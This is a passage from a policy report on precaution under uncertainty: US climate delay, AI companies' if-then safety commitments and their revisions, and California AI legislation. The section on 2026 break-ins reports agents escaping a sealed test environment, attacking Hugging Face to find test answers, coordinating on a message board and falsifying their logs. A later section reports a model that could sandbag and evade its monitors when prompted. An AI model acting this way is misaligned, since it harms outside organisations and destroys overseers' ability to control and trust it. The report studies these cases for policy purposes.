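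Some emissions cuts needed no new technology, since Americans in 2002 already knew how to build more efficient cars and buildings and how to burn gas instead of coal. The argument for delay was strong for replacing the whole energy system in the 1990s, but it applied only weakly to these cheaper steps.

### Evidence, cost, interests and bargaining

Waiting for evidence was not the only cause of the American delay. The clearest sign of this is a Senate vote in July 1997, months before governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol. Senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution saying that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or seriously harmed the American economy. Neither condition concerned the science. Robert Byrd, the coal-state senator who had helped block acid rain bills, was one of the resolution's two sponsors.

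Congress also failed to act after EPA officially judged the evidence sufficient. In June 2009, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill capping greenhouse gas emissions. EPA made its endangerment finding that December. Senate leaders gave up on the bill in July 2010 without holding a vote.

European governments had the same IPCC reports and capped emissions from power stations and large factories in 2005, which shows that the science of the early 2000s was strong enough for some governments to act on. They differ from the United States in many ways, including how much coal and oil they produce, so the comparison does not isolate any one cause of the difference in policy.

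International bargaining was a real obstacle that better evidence about the climate would not have removed. Suppose that cutting a ton of carbon dioxide prevents $50 of damage worldwide, including $5 in the United States. Acting alone, the United States gains only if the cut costs less than $5. If every country makes the same cut, all of them may gain even at $40 a ton, but each would gain more by leaving the cuts to the others. The ozone treaty was easier because the United States expected to gain from it even after paying its own costs. Bush and the Senate both objected that Kyoto set no limits for China and India, whose emissions did later grow enormously.

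Demands for more evidence also let people hide other motives. In a memo from about 2002, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz warned that voters would change their views if they came to believe scientists agreed. He advised politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He later said he had been wrong about the climate. When a party uses uncertainty as a tactic, nobody can tell from its speeches how much its members would have done if the doubts had gone away, but the 1997 vote suggests that most senators would have done little.

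The delay in setting vehicle standards can be roughly divided by cause. In 2003, EPA gave scientific uncertainty as one of several reasons for not regulating, behind its claim that it had no authority, so the demand for evidence can explain only part of the first four years. After that, the delay came mainly from a legal fight and then from one administration's reluctance. The Clean Air Act's evidence test probably shortened the wait overall, because Congress never passed a cap and, without the test, the petitioners of 1999 would have had nothing to take to court.

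## What AI companies did when models neared their safety thresholds

Several AI companies have written trigger rules for their own models, and these are far more detailed than Bush's climate promise. In these *if-then commitments*, a company names a dangerous capability, describes the tests that would reveal it, and promises certain safeguards, or a halt, if a model turns out to have it. The commitments began as voluntary pledges, and each company can still rewrite its own.

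In 2025 and 2026, models reached or neared several of the thresholds. The companies added safeguards quickly, often before they had proof of danger. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it, and OpenAI only partly kept its promise to halt.

### Where the commitments came from

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it remained committed to these promises. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found conditions for halting development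 in eight companies' policies.

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained the reasoning in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users cannot easily get that help. A company that doubts models will ever be able to do this loses little by agreeing, and one that expects it soon has a reason to prepare.

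OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, has two levels. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

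In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. In either case, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

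A test score alone does not trigger the halt. OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset pass marks, and may then ask experts to probe the model. A group of senior staff weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. A board committee oversees them. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high.

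### Acting on doubt in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In one trial, people who planned a mock bioweapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that it did.

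OpenAI took a similar step that summer. In June it described the protections it was preparing as its models approached the High level in biology. In July it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached that level, though it had no definitive evidence that the product had done so. In August, Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini had reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons.

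Adding safeguards because "we cannot rule it out" reverses the burden of proof. Tests can leave it unclear whether a model has a dangerous capability. Under this standard an unclear result requires safeguards, whereas a company that acts only on proof of danger would add none. Anthropic had written this standard into its policy in October 2024, when it said it would treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show otherwise.

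Under Page's formula, acting on such weak evidence makes sense when a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, smaller programs that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones. A false alarm would have meant using some computing power unnecessarily and annoying some biologists who asked harmless questions. Anthropic (2026) later described the cost to the company as reasonable.

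The stricter safeguards also had to protect the model from theft, but Anthropic lowered this requirement shortly before it applied. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, it changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

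In December 2025, OpenAI went further and began planning as though its new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). This means that nobody has to wait for a test result before putting safeguards in place.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic said in its 2023 policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). By early 2026 its models were nearing one of the higher thresholds, the ability to automate AI research. Reaching it would oblige Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the main risks of *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

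On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, much as crossing the threshold would have required. This precaution was sensible and, again, fairly easy to take.

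Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy had matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as nonbinding. It also adds reports on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

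Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to adopt safeguards too, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case and persuaded few people. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

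In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Anthropic's defenders reply that it could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might relax its safeguards if rivals did not adopt similar ones. That is true, but many readers had understood the promise as unconditional, and Anthropic had done little to correct them.

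The third reason is the hardest to dismiss. If one company stops and its rivals do not, less careful developers may release the same dangerous models. But Anthropic knew this in 2023. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that was becoming a real possibility.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, so a pause would be its own choice.

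### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025, before any model reached the High level. It stopped tracking persuasion and said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The old framework's limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, so a high-risk model could already be released if its safeguards worked. The change was therefore smaller than it sounds in Fortune (2025), which reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium.

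OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. To use the clause on rivals, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Even so, the clause lets OpenAI lower its standard in response to another company's lapse.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and therefore a new California law. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI rolls out a model at this level across the company. OpenAI replied that this applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. The framework mentions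 that ability when it describes the danger, but not when it lists the required safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
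| 18 August | Said it had paused some training for two weeks, was holding back its largest run and would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | Judged that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities |

OpenAI responded within a day of reaching its conclusion, far faster than any government in the earlier cases. But it did not halt Astra's development, and allowed work that met the new controls to continue. This could be defended on a literal reading of the framework, which calls for a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, because OpenAI announced stricter ones the same day. However, OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. No such update came, so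 OpenAI was working out the standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it.

The measures still used substantial computing power and could interrupt work. OpenAI now checks its most capable models' internal activity at every step during training and tests that involve tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that these checks use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitor. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the training or test.

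It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused, because the two-week training pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible, which was not Astra, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The threshold approach failed here in the way critics of waiting would expect, since OpenAI reserved its strictest precautions for models it believed to be dangerous and misjudged which ones were.

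OpenAI's plan to revise the framework came 11 days after Astra neared the top threshold. The company's stated reason was that future models need safeguards throughout training, which the existing framework did not fully cover. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated from 2023. Late in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. This requirement would reverse the default for training as well as release, but OpenAI was still working on a framework to put it into practice.

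The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses such risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Google DeepMind and the direction of change

Google DeepMind has made fewer dramatic changes, partly because it promised less. In its first framework, it promised that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would either put work on hold or adopt additional protocols, and the second option allowed it to keep the promise without stopping work.

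Later versions of Google DeepMind's framework mostly expanded it. In September 2025 the company introduced a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling, and that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026 it added a new kind of capability level and a higher security standard. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed both additions but found the new governance section thin and criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

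| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Regular tests every six months instead of three | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion removed, clause on rivals added | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Looser |
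| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Threshold for harmful manipulation added | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause removed, regular risk reports added | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | New capability levels and a higher security standard | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Its oversight trust can approve outside reviewers | Tighter |

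Some revisions are harder to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that its threshold for automated research meant doubling the overall pace of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers could become twice as productive without progress becoming twice as fast, so this reading probably lets models become more capable before the threshold applies, though Anthropic regarded it as a clarification. In May the company changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, saying the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. Its August risk report lists another update to the research threshold, and by December the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026).

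The ozone treaty showed that frequent revision need not be a problem. Governments revised it on the advice of outside panels, and the old cuts stayed in force unless governments agreed on new ones. An AI company, by contrast, can change its own threshold, and nothing requires it to keep the old one.

### How good are the tests as evidence?

Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about a pathogen is easier than growing one. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

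Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI worried that its training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also broke out of a well-protected web browser in an expert-led assessment. These results are much better evidence of dangerous capability than a perfect score because the model did the dangerous thing itself, which biologists cannot safely test in their own field.

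Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its conclusions, since models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to sandbag and told it to evade detection, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This does not show that it would sandbag or evade detection unprompted. In other tests, it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

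A made-up example shows how these problems affect a trigger rule. Suppose that, before any testing, a new model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous.

| Test | Harmless models that score high | Dangerous models that score low | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 5% | 5% | 89% | 2% |
| Too easy | 90% | 1% | 32% | 4% |
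| Open to sandbagging | 5% | 50% | 81% | 18% |

If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are justified under Page's formula whenever the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. With the reliable test, the decision depends on the score. When the test is too easy, nearly every model scores high and gets the safeguards, though a high score barely changes the chance of danger from 30 per cent. When models can sandbag, even a low score leaves enough doubt to justify safeguards, so the test no longer affects the decision.

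A needless halt might harm a company as much as missing the danger would, in which case halting is worthwhile only if the danger is at least 50 per cent likely. A test that is too easy can never justify that much confidence. This may be why companies responded to unclear results by adding classifiers and monitoring but seldom by halting anything. A company that sets an evidence threshold for a halt needs much better tests than it would for cheap safeguards, or it needs to promise to halt on weaker evidence.

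Companies also judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, although they lose money if they decide it has. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted to several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders knew of them mainly because it chose to do so.

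### Safeguards came sooner than pauses

The evidence suggests that thresholds do more than give companies an excuse to wait. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, which were ready when it needed them in 2025. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, so it did nearly four weeks of extra security work before release. Both companies might have done some of this anyway, since a disaster traced to one of their models would be ruinous. But a written rule gave staff a reason to do the work before release and gave outsiders a standard to check it against.

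Companies have a worse record of keeping their promises to stop, although they did sometimes slow down. On 14 August 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public.

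On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model after all, holding it back for six weeks while it strengthened protections against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic itself would decide whether six weeks was long enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

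*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the argument that a company cannot afford to pause alone. The delay was modest, though. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, which is much easier to accept than the pause in training that Anthropic had promised in 2023. A company can keep improving and testing a model during a pause in releases, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests.

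## California's path from a veto to proposals for binding AI rules

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies hire outside auditors and keep the means to shut down their models. Over the next two years, AI agents that several companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Newsom then asked state agencies how to require both outside audits and a means of shutdown.

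### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid.

The bill required developers to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and build a way to shut it down completely before training such a model. They then had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill also put duties on the cloud companies that rent out computing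 power for training, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his concern that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

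The second objection is stronger than the first, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger and a small specialised model might do great harm. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he insisted that any California law be based on "empirical evidence and science". He asked three experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help produce a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most capable models and their risks.

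Newsom's deferral came with a research project, but it was open-ended. He did not say what the analysis would have to show before he would sign a bill like SB 1047, or who would decide whether it had done so.

### What the experts concluded

The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the group's final report on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took a broader view of evidence than the veto had implied, drawing on historical cases, modelling and simulation as well as experiments. It argued that governments can act on well-founded predictions without first observing the harm, and gave the example that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be devastating.

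The group warned that the opportunity to set up good rules might not last. It was unsure whether the people who feared the most extreme risks were right, but wrote that if they were, inaction would be very harmful.

The experts published a draft in March, and by June they saw mounting signs that the newest models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, according to *California takes another crack at regulating AI*. Three months of research had changed the evidence as much as decades would have for benzene or climate sensitivity.

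The group neither backed nor opposed any bill. It mainly recommended "trust, but verify," an approach in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and outsiders would check. The group could have judged whether the evidence was sufficient for stricter rules, but Newsom, who appointed it, had not asked it to, and it did not do so on its own.

### What SB 53 requires

In July 2025 Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the panel's advice, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

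The law's heaviest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state sets no safety standard of its own, so a company can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

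Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The largest companies must send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees responsible for safety if they report a serious danger or a violation.

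Legislators had narrowed the bill to reduce opposition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

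Because the law was meant to inform later policy, the last change mattered most. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it generates evidence about AI risks while letting companies choose their own methods. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the governor's panel. But investigators learn most of what they know about rare disasters from near misses, which airlines report so that engineers can fix faults before they kill anyone. The amended SB 53 usually did not require AI companies to report near misses.

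### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems within hours. Days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

According to KQED's summary of OpenAI's account, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block attacks and confined the models to an isolated test environment with one indirect link to the internet. The models escaped through that link, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing.

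METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left notes for one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some had falsified parts of their own activity logs. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The investigation was independent but narrow. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or how well it had responded. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did but of little use in judging how easily OpenAI could have stopped them.

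Other cases became public around the same time. A day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Meta said one of its models had entered an outside company's systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did.

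Anthropic's cases partly reflect a human mistake, since the models believed, or had been told, that nothing was real. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents left an environment that the company had deliberately sealed, and some hid what they had done. None of the incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone. They showed that developers can lose control of their models, which many people had called science fiction in 2024, but not that a loss of control would cause mass casualties.

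### Why the state received no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury resulting from stolen model files or a loss of control. A third requires that a catastrophic risk has materialized, which would have meant more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. The attack clearly met none of these three definitions.

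The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and some agents falsified their logs without being asked to. A stricter official might have decided that the exclusion did not apply, but the state would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

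Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The office's first yearly summary of incidents was not due until January 2027, so legislators learned about the break-ins from the companies, the victims and the press.

In late August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request shows that the break-ins changed OpenAI's position as well as politicians' views, although the company was large and under investigation, so it also had reasons to look cooperative, and its smaller rivals would find new rules harder to afford. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its products lacked adequate safeguards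 (Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

### The September order and the November recommendations

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend new safety laws by 16 November. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, he wanted outside evaluation of models, independent checks on the frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a "kill switch", and reports on a wider range of incidents, including losses of control like those of the summer.

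He had also just signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a system of *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

The agencies worked with four outside experts and published their recommendations on 18 November in an 85-page report. The table compares the recommendations with the earlier bills.

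| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes a plan and takes reasonable care | Developer publishes and follows its own framework | State sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Independent testing during training, development and release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | Developer must be able to, and the state can order it |
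| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| AI that designs its successors | No limit | No limit | State can impose one |

Mandatory audits, the ability to shut models down and faster reporting revive parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The state-set standards, the state's power to order a shutdown and the power to limit AI that builds its successors go further than that bill.

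In that last process, which experts call *recursive self-improvement*, an AI model designs a better model, which then designs an even better one, without human input. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should have the power to cap it. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

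The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). According to the same article, a METR employee had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want more work from them. To address this, the report suggests that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that a company could not pick a lenient one. In the Office of the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI praised the report but noted that it left the Legislature to decide who would choose and pay the auditors.

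None of the recommendations is law yet. On 1 December Newsom said four legislators had drafted bills based on them, and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could start preparing. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that senators Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney have proposed bills on the pace of AI development and on safety standards. A new Legislature meets on 7 December, and Newsom hands over to Xavier Becerra in January. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

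If the governor calls a special session, new laws could take effect immediately, according to Newsom. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect on 1 January 2028, almost a year and a half after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has also been moving toward binding rules. A draft Senate bill in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill could have cancelled California's rules before most of them existed.

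The proposals that followed leave room for stricter state laws. On 19 November three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine companies for violations, and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Sara Jacobs, one of the three, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

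By 4 December the outline had become a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rivals, Democratic representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ over who tests models and how much the government prescribes. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet federal safety standards. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. The oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal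 safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing any advanced model.

None of these bills has passed either chamber. The current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in January 2027, most of the duties it places on companies would begin in the summer of 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

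### Would SB 1047 have prevented the break-ins?

Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. He is probably right that the bill would have applied to OpenAI, but it is less likely that it would have prevented the attack.

If signed, SB 1047 would have been in force since the start of 2025. But its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the attack began in an evaluation. The bill's duty to take reasonable care also covered evaluations, but it concerned mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more. A company could have judged in good faith that a hacking test in a sealed environment carried no such risk.

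A kill switch would not have helped much either. OpenAI could already turn off its own agents, but it did not do so in time because it did not realise what they were doing. Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

SB 1047's audits and reporting duty had a better chance of helping. If OpenAI's safety plan had promised monitoring, an auditor visiting in early 2026 might have noticed that the company was not monitoring the model responsible. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. If the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May met that test, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state within three days, weeks before the main attack. Officials would still have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to change its tests.

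So the bill probably would not have stopped the first break-in at any company, but it might have prevented some later ones by making the early ones known. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, told Mission Local that without the veto, the state could have started work on mandatory audits and measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto had set state policy back about two years.

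The delay had some benefits too. In 2024 legislators worried mostly about weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and SB 1047 put no limit on AI that designs its successors. The 2026 proposals address that, as well as unsafe testing inside companies, where the break-ins started. But a law passed in 2024 could have been amended, and most of its requirements would have been inexpensive for the companies it covered.

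### Did evidence change the policy?

Newsom issued his order about two months after OpenAI admitted to the attack, and asked for several measures he had previously rejected. A defender of the veto could say that waiting for evidence worked as it should, because the governor wanted proof that the danger was real and acted soon after he got it.

Other pressures were also growing. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Dario Amodei called for slower development. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the same. Newsom is also a likely candidate for president in 2028. The break-ins prompted much of this pressure, so it is hard to tell how much he was responding to the evidence and how much to the alarm it caused.

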